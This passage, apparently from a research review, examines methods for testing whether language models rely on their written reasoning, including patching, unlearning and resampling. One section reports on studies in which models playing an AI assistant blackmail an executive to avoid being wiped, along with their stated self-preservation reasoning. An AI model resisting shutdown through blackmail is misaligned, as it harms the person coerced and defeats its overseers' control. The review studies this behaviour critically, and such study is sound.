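Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, use patching to compute a score for each layer, the CoT Mediation Index. They run the model on two prompts, one with reasoning before the answer and one without. At layer ℓ, they overwrite the activations at the reasoning tokens with activations from the prompt that has no reasoning, and record how far the log-probability of a reference answer falls. This is $\Delta_{\text{cot}}$. They then patch equally many random tokens outside the reasoning and average the fall over several draws to get $\Delta_{\text{ctrl}}$. A rise counts as a fall of zero. The index is

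$$\text{CMI}_\ell = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{cot}} - \Delta_{\text{ctrl}})}{\max(\Delta_{\text{cot}} + \Delta_{\text{ctrl}},\ 0.001)},$$

and they set it to zero if the two falls add up to less than 0.0001. With drops of 2.0 at the reasoning tokens and 0.5 at the control tokens, the index is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. They call the remaining 0.4 the bypass.

The control is a good idea, because almost any patch disturbs a model a little. But an index of 0.6 doesn't mean that 60% of the effect passed through the reasoning. Drops of 0.002 and 0.0005 also give 0.6, although a drop of 0.002 lowers the answer's probability by only 0.2%, while a drop of 2.0 lowers it by 86%. And if the control drop were 2.5 instead of 0.5, the index would be zero. The model would then be classified as bypassing its reasoning completely, even though patching the reasoning tokens did exactly as much damage as before, because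 patching the control tokens, which can include the question, did more.

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues give another reason to interpret zero effects cautiously. Attention moves information between positions, so the model may read the reasoning in an early layer and store what it needs at other tokens. Patching the reasoning tokens in a later layer then has no effect, even though the model used the reasoning. A zero effect therefore shows only that no influence remains at those positions in that layer.

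Models keep important information in unlikely places. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) examined how a suggestion in the prompt affects two models. Patching the question's tokens and "filler" tokens, such as line breaks and punctuation, recovered about 2.3 to 8.1 times as much of the suggestion's effect as patching the same number of random tokens. An experimenter who patched only the meaningful words of a reasoning step could miss information stored at the next line break.

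On StrategyQA's general-knowledge questions, the index averaged over all layers was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 0.0065 for the much larger phi-4 and 0.0000 for Qwen3-4B. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues suggest that training a model to reason increases its reliance on reasoning, but that size alone does not.

The experiments are too limited to support that. The first covered 20 questions, and its "reasoning" was a list of facts and sub-questions taken from the dataset, not written by the models. A second, on common misconceptions, found that almost all scores were near zero. But its prompts contained only the words "Let's think step by step" followed by the answer, so there was no reasoning to bypass. A third used grade-school mathematics and an old conversational model, DialoGPT. Scores ranged from 0 to 0.868 across 20 problems, and the paper describes the zeros as consistent with post-hoc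 rationalisation. But the workings again came from the dataset, so they can't be the model's own rationalisation.

### Patching a step with a known target

A fall in the answer's probability doesn't show that the model used a step's content. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) found, on 32 word problems, that reasoning activations still helped somewhat when patched from one problem into another. Such activations must therefore carry some general help with reasoning that is unrelated to the particular step.

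Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane avoid this problem by predicting the new answer in advance, as known-target text edits do. Their prompts list facts about invented names, so the model can't answer from memory. In one prompt, the rival of Velk is Grunkum, and the teacher of Grunkum is Tassip. Asked for the teacher of Velk's rival, the model writes "Step 1: Grunkum", then "Step 2: Tassip", and answers Tassip. In a second version of the prompt, the rival of Velk is Morlen. Both versions state that Morlen's teacher is Dask. The experimenters save the activations at "Morlen" from the second version. They then rerun the first version, replace the activations at "Grunkum" in one layer with the saved ones, and let the model continue. A model that uses its stated step should now answer Dask.

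Each real problem required two to six lookups. Qwen3-4B solved 224 of the 250 problems in the required format, which allowed 851 patches, one for each usable stated step.

| Intervention on Qwen3-4B | Share of answers that changed to the predicted one |
|---|---|
| Editing the name in the text | 88.2% |
| Patching the source fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Patching the stated step at layer 4 | 78.3% |
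| Patching the stated step at layer 8 | 76.9% |
| Putting the same activations at a random position | 11.3% |
| Patching after the model has answered | 0% |

This is strong evidence that the model used its steps, because each prompt contains dozens of names, and a patch that merely disrupted the model would rarely make it output the one name that the altered step implies.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane treat the 83% as a ceiling because the model writes all its reasoning afresh when they patch the fact itself, so no patch to a later step should do better. They report that patching the stated step achieves about 96% of this ceiling, but their figures give about 93% (76.9/83), or 94% with the better result at layer 4. The text edits reached 88.2%, which is above the supposed ceiling. The 83% must therefore be a limit on this kind of patching, and the model may rely on its steps more than that.

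### Does editing the text overstate reliance?

On the same items, text edits changed the answer as predicted 11.4 percentage points more often than patches at layer 8. Only the text edit worked in 111 cases, and only the patch worked in 14. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate reliance and that their scores are best read as upper bounds. The gap was 20.2 points on problems with two lookups and 6.6 on those with six, so they consider text edits most misleading on easy problems, where the reasoning is most fluent.

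The same gap would appear if patching one layer understated reliance, and there is good reason to expect that it does. A step can affect later tokens only through the activations at that step's tokens. Editing the step's text changes those activations in every layer, so it also intervenes on the computation, and more thoroughly than a patch at one layer. A patch at layer 8 leaves the original name encoded in the layers below, and that information can still reach later tokens.

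Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, compared the two kinds of patch directly, though on a different task. They asked models to grade solutions to mathematics problems in which the reasoning was flawed but the final answer was right. They took solutions that a model had wrongly approved, raised the final answer by one, and counted how often the verdict flipped. They made this change in the text, in the answer's activations at all layers, or at one layer:

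| Model | Text | All layers | One layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |

For the three Qwen models, patching every layer had almost the same effect as changing the text, and patching one layer had about half the effect. For GPT-oss-20B, even patching every layer fell 14 points short of the effect of changing the text. The comparison between one layer and all layers probably exaggerates how much of the effect is lost by patching only layer 8 in the lookup experiment, because Sun and colleagues chose their single layer for a different purpose. They used the layer from which they could best read off whether the model represented a solution as valid. For Qwen3-4B this was layer 19, and in the lookup experiment, patches to that model had stopped working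 by layer 20.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane could also transplant only part of a name when the two names had different numbers of tokens. They acknowledge this, and also that patching the earliest layers is close to swapping the word itself. On balance, the evidence suggests that their patches understate reliance. Patching all layers on the same lookup problems would mostly settle the question. If the rate rose from 77% to about 88%, their use of a single layer would explain the gap.

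Text edits can also understate how much a model relies on a step. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, studied GPT-OSS-20B as it added three-digit numbers step by step, for example 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541. When they changed the second 511 to 611, the next number should have become 641. At this step, the model wrote the number implied by the edit only 21.1% of the time. Patching the same change into a single layer between 5 and 19 had a much larger effect. When they patched an earlier or later layer, the model mostly kept its original number.

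Kang and colleagues suspected that the early layers detect the contradiction and the model then pays less attention to the altered number. To test this, they recorded the model's attention patterns on unaltered sums and forced it to use them on the altered ones. The rate rose to 73.3%. It was 14.7% when they used attention patterns from other altered sums, so forcing a pattern was not enough by itself to produce the rise. The model therefore probably relies on this step far more in ordinary use than the text edit suggests. The 73.3% isn't a clean measure of that reliance either, because the experimenters made the model use a number it would otherwise have discounted.

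For the smaller model in the lookup study, Qwen3-1.7B, the rate under patching fell from 68.4% on problems with two lookups to 29.7% on those with six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane describe its reasoning on the harder problems as decorative. But its rate under text edits was only 9 to 19 points higher throughout, so that rate also fell steeply, from at least 77% to at most 49%. Even after accepting the altered name, a model still has to complete the remaining lookups correctly, and some of this weak model's failures may be mistakes in those lookups.

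### Why the same model can score 77% and zero

Qwen3-4B followed 76.9% of the patches to its stated steps, yet its mediation index on StrategyQA was zero in every layer. Information moving to other positions doesn't explain this. In the first layer, almost no information from the reasoning has reached later tokens, so a patch there should have had some effect if the model used the reasoning at all.

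Both results could be correct, because the studies differ. A model cannot look up the teacher of an invented person without finding the intermediate names, but it may know from its training whether a general-knowledge claim is true. In the lookup study, the model also wrote the steps itself, while on StrategyQA it received notes it may not have needed.

But the index could have been zero even if the model had used the notes, because it subtracts the damage caused by control patches, which may have fallen on essential words in the question. The replacement activations are also a problem because they come from the same token positions in a prompt without reasoning. That prompt is much shorter and ends before most of those positions, so it is unclear what the patch put there. The lookup study, by contrast, replaced one name with another and reported its control separately. The 76.9% is good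 evidence that Qwen3-4B can depend on its written steps, but the zero is poor evidence that it bypasses them on general-knowledge questions.

### How the replacement affects the score

Research on circuits has examined the choice of replacement more closely. A circuit is a small part of a network that is thought to account for most of the network's performance on a task. Researchers test a circuit by disabling (ablating) everything outside it and measuring how much of the network's performance remains, which they call the circuit's faithfulness. Faithfulness means something different for explanations, and a circuit can recover all of a model's performance on a task that involves no written reasoning.

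The best-known example is GPT-2's ability to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Let M be the lead of the right name over the wrong one in the full network, measured in logits, and F the lead when only the circuit is working. The score is

$$\text{performance recovered} = 100 \times \frac{F}{M}.$$

The first reported score for this circuit was 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with small changes to the method. They disabled connections instead of whole components, used activations from one other sentence instead of an average over many, or disabled components at every token instead of selected ones. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below zero.

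The score even depends on whether we average the leads or the percentages. Suppose the full network's leads on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.3. Averaging the leads first gives 3.3/4.1, or 80%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 300%, gives 188%. Miller and colleagues found the same kind of difference in real data, along with individual sentences that scored tens of thousands of percent.

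They argue that there is often no correct choice of ablation, because the ablation helps define the task. One of their examples is a tiny hand-built network that calculates the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing that connection's activation with one from another input changes nothing, so the connection appears unnecessary. Replacing the activation with zeros removes the position information and breaks the network. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether keeping track of position counts as part of the task.

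The same ambiguity affects the reasoning tests. Patching in an activation from a prompt without reasoning removes everything the reasoning contributed, including its format and the signal that an answer is due. Patching in an activation from a run that names Morlen instead of Grunkum changes little besides the name. The first kind of patch measures whether the answer depends on having any reasoning at all, and the second measures whether it depends on the reasoning's content.

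Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms inside models, try to standardise the score. They subtract the performance of a network in which everything has been disabled, written ∅:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where C is the circuit, N the full network and m the logit difference. If the full network scores 5, the circuit 4 and the disabled network 1, f is 0.75, while the older formula gives 80%. They measure f for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and report two results. The area under the curve rewards circuits that perform well. The area between the curve and 1 penalises any departure from the full network's behaviour, including better performance.

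The choice of replacement activations still affects which method scores best. On the John and Mary task in GPT-2, one method's average distance from the full network was 0.03 with activations from a contrasting sentence and 0.28 with averages, where lower is better. The benchmark disables components by swapping in activations from contrasting sentences, so it favours circuits found the same way, as its creators acknowledge. They also trained a network to contain a known circuit, which allows a more neutral check. On that network, averages scored 0.78 and contrasting sentences 0.73, where higher is better.

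Every published test of reliance on reasoning has this problem, because each must replace what it removes with something else. In practice, researchers can address it by naming the replacement whenever they report a score and checking whether another reasonable replacement gives a similar score.

### Removing shared features

An activation mixes many kinds of information. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary, each ideally representing one concept. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use these features in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* to examine whether a model's reasoning involves the same concepts as its direct answer.

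They run the model twice on each question, once with an immediate answer and once with an answer after reasoning, and list the features active at the answer in each run. They then subtract the features that appear on both lists from the activation in the direct run. If r is the original activation, r′ the activation without the shared features and ŷ the model's answer, the score is

$$\Delta p = P(\hat y \mid r) - P(\hat y \mid r').$$

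Removing the shared features substantially lowered the answer's probability in most of the five models. Removing the same number of random features had almost no effect, even when the experimenters matched the size of the change. The effect usually peaked in the middle to late layers, for example at layer 31 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score differed by up to 0.3 between neighbouring layers, so a result from one layer may not hold at the next.

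The amount of overlap was a poor predictor of its importance. When the similarity between the two runs was above the median, Δp was above its own median 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if similarity and Δp were unrelated. Wang and colleagues rightly conclude that finding the same concepts in both runs doesn't show that those concepts cause the answer.

A large Δp can't be evidence that the answer relies on the reasoning text, though it has been interpreted as evidence that the reasoning is faithful. The direct run contains no reasoning text, so removing features from it shows only what the direct answer depends on. If a model always computed its answer from the question without using the reasoning text it wrote, the runs with and without that text would involve much the same computation and share many important features, so Δp would still be high.

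Repeating the ablation in the run with reasoning produced similarly large effects. But the features in that run may also come directly from the question, so the difficulty remains. To show that they depend on the reasoning text, an experimenter would have to change a reasoning step and check that the features at the answer change with it.

Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the activations in the MIB benchmark, which tests whether methods can find a known variable inside a model. A small effect from intervening on one of these features might therefore mean that the autoencoder divided up the concept badly.

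### Unlearning a step

Tutek and colleagues change the model's weights to make it forget a fact stated in its reasoning. If the model bases its answer on that fact, the answer should change, even when the model answers without writing out any reasoning.

They first have the model write a chain of thought and split it into sentences. For each sentence, they train a fresh copy of the model for five rounds to make that sentence less likely. The training changes only one set of weights in each layer, in a part of the network that earlier research had linked to stored facts. It targets only nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers, because models in earlier attempts had often lost the ability to write reasoning at all. They then have each altered copy answer the original question directly.

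The hard score is 1 if forgetting any one of the sentences changes the answer:

$$\text{FF-Hard} = \mathbf{1}\big[\,y^{(i)*} \neq y \text{ for at least one sentence } i\,\big],$$

where y is the original answer and $y^{(i)*}$ the answer after the model has unlearned sentence i. The soft score measures each sentence's importance by the probability that the original answer loses:

$$\text{FF-Soft}^{(i)} = p(y \mid \mathcal{M}) - p(y \mid \mathcal{M}^{(i)*}).$$

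If forgetting a sentence lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, that sentence scores 0.6. A negative score means forgetting the sentence raised the probability.

Four models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions from four datasets. The share of chains with a hard score of 1 ranged from 22% to 71%. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, unlearning changed the answer more often than inserting a mistake into the text did. Tutek and colleagues suggest that text edits may therefore underestimate faithfulness. Their claim concerns the knowledge behind an answer, so it doesn't really conflict with Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's opposite conclusion, which concerns the influence of a written step.

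Unlearning might change answers simply by damaging the model. Tutek and colleagues checked this on 20 other questions from the same dataset, where the altered models kept 95% to 99.5% of their answers. Scores on a general exam barely changed. These are good controls, but a chain gets a hard score of 1 if unlearning any one of its sentences changes the answer, so accidental changes add up across sentences. The chains had about five sentences each. If each round of unlearning changed 2% of answers by accident, about 10% of chains would score 1 from damage alone, and at 5%, about 23% would. Most of the measured rates are well above that. Unlearning unrelated sentences and recomputing the hard score would show how much to subtract.

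A score of 0 is harder to interpret. The training may have failed to remove the fact, the model may have had another route to the same answer, or the reasoning may have been unfaithful. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds. They also found that stronger unlearning correlated with more changed answers (0.935), which they take as a sign that the chains are generally faithful. But stronger unlearning would also change more answers if it did more general damage to the model, so the correlation is weaker evidence of faithfulness than its size suggests.

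The sentences that mattered most to the model's answer often differed from those people found most relevant. Participants' ratings of how well each sentence supported the answer had a correlation of only 0.15 with the soft score.

Tutek and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues after them, include only questions that the model answers the same way with and without reasoning. They need this restriction because they test the direct answer, and the reasoning can't explain a direct answer that it contradicts. But the restriction excludes every question on which writing the reasoning changed the answer, and those are the clearest cases of reliance on the text. It would have removed most of the algebra problems in the 2023 damage tests, where the reasoning changed more than 60% of the answers.

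## Resampling the reasoning the model would itself write

Text edits, patches and unlearning can put a model in a state it would never have reached by itself. Resampling avoids this by having the model write its own replacement text. The experimenter cuts a chain of thought just before the step of interest, lets the model continue from there many times, and compares the resulting answers with those the model gives when the step stays in.

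Macar and colleagues argue for resampling in *Thought Branches*, which also contains the transplant experiment with hints. A reasoning model picks its tokens partly at random, so one prompt can lead to many different chains of thought. A single chain doesn't show what the model would have answered if, say, its twelfth sentence had been different. To measure a sentence's effect, Macar and colleagues regenerate the text from that point and compare the spread of answers.

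### From tokens to sentences

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) swapped in other likely tokens at each position, had the model finish the text, and looked for "forking tokens", whose replacement leads to a very different outcome. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to whole sentences in reasoning models. They studied one correct and one incorrect chain for each of ten mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 25 to 75% of the time. The chains averaged 144 sentences, and each sentence required 100 continuations, so a typical chain could take more than 14,000.

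In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model is at first on course to answer 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 0110 in binary and its initial zero doesn't count. At sentence 13, the model starts to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and its chance of eventually answering correctly rises sharply. Early answering doesn't detect this change, because a model forced to answer at sentence 13 hasn't done the conversion yet.

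The two methods also gave different results about which kinds of sentences matter most. Calculations affected the answers most under early answering, but under resampling, plans and expressions of uncertainty, such as "Wait, I made a mistake", mattered more than calculations or recalled facts. A calculation often follows almost automatically from an earlier plan, so rewriting the calculation changes little.

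### Three scores

The basic score is counterfactual importance. Let $S_i$ be the original sentence and $T_i$ the sentence the model writes in its place. Let A be the final answer with $S_i$ kept and A′ the final answer after $T_i$. Then

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \|\ p(A)\,\big].$$

A model often writes nearly the same sentence again, so the condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ keeps only replacements that differ in meaning. The experimenters turn both sentences into vectors with a small language model and count them as different if the vectors' similarity is below the median.

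KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q, and is zero when they are identical:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

Suppose a model either blackmails someone or doesn't. It does so in 50% of continuations when a certain sentence stays in, and in 20% when it writes something different. Using natural logarithms, the sentence's importance is

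$$0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.5} + 0.8\log\frac{0.8}{0.5} \approx 0.19.$$

If the rate had risen to 80% instead, the score would also be 0.19. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) object that the score doesn't distinguish increases from decreases, and that shifts among irrelevant answers raise it. On a mathematics problem, for example, a sentence could score highly because it changed one wrong answer into another.

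Another weakness of counterfactual importance is that the model may write the deleted idea again a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore measure a sentence's resilience, the number of resampling rounds in which its content reappears. They resample from the sentence and search the new text for its closest match. If the match is similar enough, they cut the text there and resample again. If a remark about survival reappears at sentence 17, then at sentence 30, and then not at all, its resilience is 2.

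Their stricter score, counterfactual++ importance, uses only continuations in which the content never comes back:

$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\ \|\ p(A)\,\big].$$

### Stated self-preservation in a blackmail scenario

Macar and colleagues applied these scores to a scenario in which a model plays Alex, an AI assistant at a consulting firm. The company's emails reveal that Kyle, the chief technology officer, is having an affair and will wipe Alex at 5 p.m. They tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.1 Nemotron Ultra and DeepSeek-R1. For each model, they collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Another model sorted the responses into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

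Some of the chains contained statements such as "My primary goal is survival," but these seemed to have little effect on whether the model resorted to blackmail. They had the lowest resilience of any category in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points with two possible outcomes and a starting rate of 50%. Sentences that planned the blackmail scored higher. Inserting extra statements about self-preservation also had almost no effect on the blackmail rate.

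The labelling instructions make the result more convincing, because they put plans that emphasised survival in the self-preservation category, which should have raised its score. The very low scores are a concern, however, because two sets of 100 continuations differ by chance even when a sentence has no effect. With an even split between two outcomes, their average divergence is about 0.01. A score well below that suggests that the outcomes hardly varied around these sentences, or that the calculation pooled or smoothed the counts. If the outcomes hardly varied, even an influential sentence could have received a low score.

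Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements are closer to rationalisations than to causes, but they call this a null finding and don't claim that it settles whether the models were trying to preserve themselves. They are right to be cautious, because resampling removes the sentence about survival from the reasoning but leaves the emails about the shutdown in the prompt.

### Handwritten sentences and resampled ones

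Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy otherwise. Most text edits in earlier experiments were off-policy. To test how much the difference matters, they tried to discourage blackmail, and whistleblowing in a similar scenario, by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, considered consequences, suggested alternatives, marked a pause or questioned the plan.

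The experimenters wrote the off-policy sentences by hand or took them from another model's reasoning or from a different run of the same model. To get on-policy sentences, they sampled many possible next sentences from the model and kept those close to the intended meaning. Off-policy sentences mostly had effects near zero on the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing, while on-policy sentences had much larger effects, with reductions of up to 100% for some targets. The pattern was similar whether the sentences were inserted at the most influential positions or at random ones.

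They also rated how the model reacted in the 128 characters after each insertion, compared with the 128 before it. Each cell gives the percentage of insertions that had no effect / that the model acknowledged without changing course / that changed its plan:

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1 / 9.7 / 64.2 | 25.7 / 3.8 / 70.5 | 24.2 / 25.9 / 49.9 |
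| Handwritten | 24.5 / 10.7 / 64.7 | 14.0 / 7.5 / 78.5 | 9.2 / 26.2 / 64.7 |
| Same model, different run | 27.6 / 10.3 / 62.0 | 17.8 / 4.5 / 77.8 | 22.5 / 28.9 / 48.6 |
| Resampled | 11.4 / 21.1 / 67.4 | 7.1 / 5.5 / 87.4 | 32.3 / 12.6 / 55.1 |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as resampled ones but barely changed the final outcome. The models probably departed from the original plan for a sentence or two and then returned to it.

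On mathematics problems, resampled sentences had no effect in 32.3% of cases, more than any other kind, compared with 9.2% for handwritten ones. Yet resampled sentences scored slightly higher on a separate 0-to-5 rating of effect size, at 3.84 against 3.49, so even the two local measures disagree. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. The lookup experiment fits this explanation, because replacing one invented name with another is an off-policy edit, yet it usually changed Qwen3-4B's answer as predicted. The evidence that off-policy edits understate reliance therefore applies mainly to open-ended decisions.

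### Why resampled sentences had more effect

A pasted sentence affects a model just as it would if the model had written it, so the resampled sentences must have differed from the others in content or position. Macar and colleagues think that text unlike the model's own triggers error correction, so the model ignores or overwrites that text.

Their examples also suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the resampled and inserted sentences express different kinds of doubt. In one chain, the model had just written that Kyle's lover might have his passcode. The resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", rejected a particular plan, and the model moved on to a plan to email the board. In another chain, the model had just written that only Kyle could start the wipe. The experimenters inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this", which questioned a fact stated in an email, and nothing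 changed.

Researchers who study the effects of language describe this problem by saying that attributes of a text are "aliased", meaning that they tend to occur together. *Text-Transport* (2023) gives the example of optimism, which usually comes with positive emotion. The natural effect of optimism includes the effect of that emotion, while the isolated effect leaves it out. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) warns that an estimate of the effect of factual errors may include part of the effect of the inflammatory language around them.

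The resampling experiment measures what happens when the model expresses doubt as it naturally would at that point, which is the right quantity for predicting the model's behaviour. The experiment doesn't show that doubt itself caused the change, since the sentence may also have pointed out a flaw in the plan. Comparing resampled and handwritten sentences that make equally specific criticisms of the same plan would help to separate the effect of doubt from the effect of pointing out a flaw.

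Macar and colleagues also gave an AI agent access to the model's token probabilities and had it write sentences to insert. These sentences still had less effect than resampled ones, so making an inserted sentence look likely was not enough to match resampling.

### Selecting on later text

Counterfactual importance selects continuations by the replacement sentence, which doesn't bias the result because that sentence is the intervention itself. Counterfactual++ importance also selects them by what the model wrote after that sentence, which can bias the result.

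Medical statistics has the same problem. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains why researchers shouldn't simply compare the survivors in two arms of a trial. If a treatment saves weak patients who would otherwise have died, the treated survivors will be weaker on average, and the treatment will look worse than it is. Randomising the treatment doesn't help, as *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (2026) points out, because the selection happens later. *When AI Generates Covariates* (2026) proves the corresponding result for text. Let Y(a) be the outcome under treatment a and Z(a) the text produced after it. Comparing cases with the same later text z gives

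$$E[\,Y(a) \mid Z(a) = z\,] - E[\,Y(a') \mid Z(a') = z\,],$$

which compares two different groups of cases and not the same group under two treatments. In the counterfactual++ score the mismatch is more obvious, because only the continuations without the original sentence go through the filter.

Suppose a remark about survival has no effect, so 50 of 100 continuations end in blackmail whether or not the model makes it. Suppose also that the model mentions survival again in 40 of the 50 continuations with blackmail and in 10 of the 50 without. The filter removes the continuations that mention survival again, leaving 10 with blackmail and 40 without, a blackmail rate of 20%. Comparing this with the true rate of 50% gives a score of 0.19, the same as if removing the remark had actually lowered the rate to 20%.

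This bias should have raised the score for self-preservation, so it probably doesn't explain why that score was close to zero. The high score for planning is more doubtful. In one planning sentence, the model plans to email Kyle and threaten to expose his affair. A model can hardly carry out the blackmail without writing something similar, so a filter that discards every continuation with such a sentence will discard most of the continuations that contain blackmail. Planning would then score highly even if the original sentence made no difference.

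Without this filter, the ordinary score was about the same for every category of sentence in the blackmail scenario. Macar and colleagues attribute this to deleted ideas coming back, which is a real problem. But the evidence for planning in this scenario still comes mainly from the score with the biased filter. The mathematics problems provide better evidence that plans matter, because planning sentences stood out there on the ordinary score.

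The filter also favours short continuations, which contain fewer sentences that might resemble the original. An experimenter could avoid both problems by rewriting the idea each time it first reappears, letting the model continue, and keeping every finished continuation. The resilience procedure is similar, but it cuts at the closest match instead of the first and stops after a set number of rounds.

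### How many continuations it takes

Du and colleagues calculate how large a change in the answer rate has to be before an experimenter can expect to detect it. With n continuations before a sentence and n after it, a test at the usual 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about

$$\delta \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where p is the starting rate. At p = 0.5, this is 28 percentage points with 50 continuations and 20 points with the 100 that Macar and colleagues used. Detecting a change of 10 points takes 392. A single sentence's score is therefore noisy, and the averages over whole categories are more reliable.

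Du and colleagues reduce the amount of resampling needed by assuming that the answer rate stays level except at a few jumps, which lets them pool the continuations from all the sentences between one jump and the next. For a small Qwen model without its thinking mode, only about 2% of steps changed the rate by clearly more than 10 percentage points. These steps were hard to recognise from their wording. In one chain, two sentences began with "Alternatively, maybe" and both checked for a mistake. The first left the chance of the final answer unchanged, while the second exposed a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

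For the hiring decisions, Macar and colleagues generated 500 chains for each résumé and name, resampled only once from each sentence, and averaged over groups of similar sentences. Sentences reminding the model that it was only deciding whether to interview the candidate raised the rate of "yes" by up to 7.5 points. For one résumé, "He's bilingual in English and Spanish" lowered it by 5.9 points. They describe remarks about overqualification as strong reasons for "no", but in their tables "So maybe he's overqualified" slightly raised the rate of "yes" for four of the eight résumés. A sentence's effect evidently depends on what comes before it, and averaging can hide this.

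Taking more samples doesn't help if the answer never varies. Du and colleagues gave a small Qwen model 100 stories about moral conflicts, with and without a hint about who was in the wrong. At least one step clearly changed the answer rate in 58% of the chains without the hint, but in only 15% of those with it, because the hinted answer was often certain from the start.

*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* avoids sampling noise by keeping one response fixed and measuring how a change to the prompt shifts the next-token probabilities at each position. This needs far fewer runs, but it can't show how the model would have continued after writing something else.

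### Steps the model always writes

Resampling measures the effect on the answer of replacing a step with what the model would otherwise have written. If the model would have written the same thing anyway, resampling shows no effect, even if the answer depends heavily on the step. In the chemistry rubric, suppose a model marks the third item false in all 100 continuations. Resampling that mark never changes the grade, even if changing it to true would.

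Du and colleagues work with a signed score called advantage, the chance of reaching the original answer after a step minus the chance just before it. They prove how it relates to a comparison with only the alternatives to that step. If A is the advantage and π the probability that the model writes the step, then

$$A_{\text{alternatives}} = \frac{A}{1 - \pi}.$$

Suppose the model writes a step with probability π = 0.9, and reaches its answer in 90% of continuations with the step and 40% without it. Before the step, the chance of that answer is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85, so the step's advantage is only 0.05. Dividing by 1 − π = 0.1 gives 0.50, the difference between 90% and 40%. But only about 10 of 100 continuations would contain an alternative step, so the estimate would be very noisy, and alternatives become rarer as π approaches 1. Counterfactual importance has the same problem when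 few resampled steps pass its filter for different meanings.

Du and colleagues accept that a logically necessary step can have zero advantage. They argue that this is useful information, because the step adds nothing to what we could already predict. Their argument is reasonable if the goal is to find turning points in a chain of thought. But a low advantage doesn't settle whether the answer depends on the step, and an off-policy edit may be the only way to find out.

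*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought* (2025) combines the two methods. It replaces a step with a corrupted one, lets the model regenerate everything after it, and counts how often a correct answer becomes wrong. On ten questions, the steps averaged a score of 0.41, where higher means more important. Pruning the chains raised the average for the remaining steps to 0.88, though removing low-scoring steps raises an average automatically. A low score is as ambiguous here as in the damage tests.

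## When the input and the reasoning would each be enough

A model that can reach the same answer in two ways can get a low score on almost every test so far. Suppose it has to add 17 and 25. It writes "7 + 5 = 12, write 2 and carry 1, then 1 + 2 + 1 = 4" and answers 42. The sum is easy enough that the model could also have found the answer directly from the question. If an experimenter deletes the written steps, the model still answers 42. If the experimenter restores the steps and hides the question when the model answers, the model reads the digits from them and again answers 42. Each deletion makes the deleted part look unnecessary, although the model could only guess if both were removed.

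Some experiments select for such questions. Wang and colleagues, for example, keep only questions that a model answers the same way with and without reasoning.

### Overdetermination

The simplest test for a cause, which lawyers call the but-for test, is whether the outcome would have happened without it. The test fails when another cause would have produced the outcome anyway. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. In overdetermination, both causes operate, as with two simultaneous fatal shots. In preemption, one cause operates and prevents the other from doing so.

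Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, offer a definition of an actual cause that covers both. In their example of overdetermination, two arsonists drop lit matches in a dry forest, and either match would burn it down. Neither match passes the but-for test. But if the second arsonist had not dropped a match, the fire would have depended on the first. Halpern and Pearl call such a supposition a contingency. In their definition, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

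1. The event and the outcome both happened.
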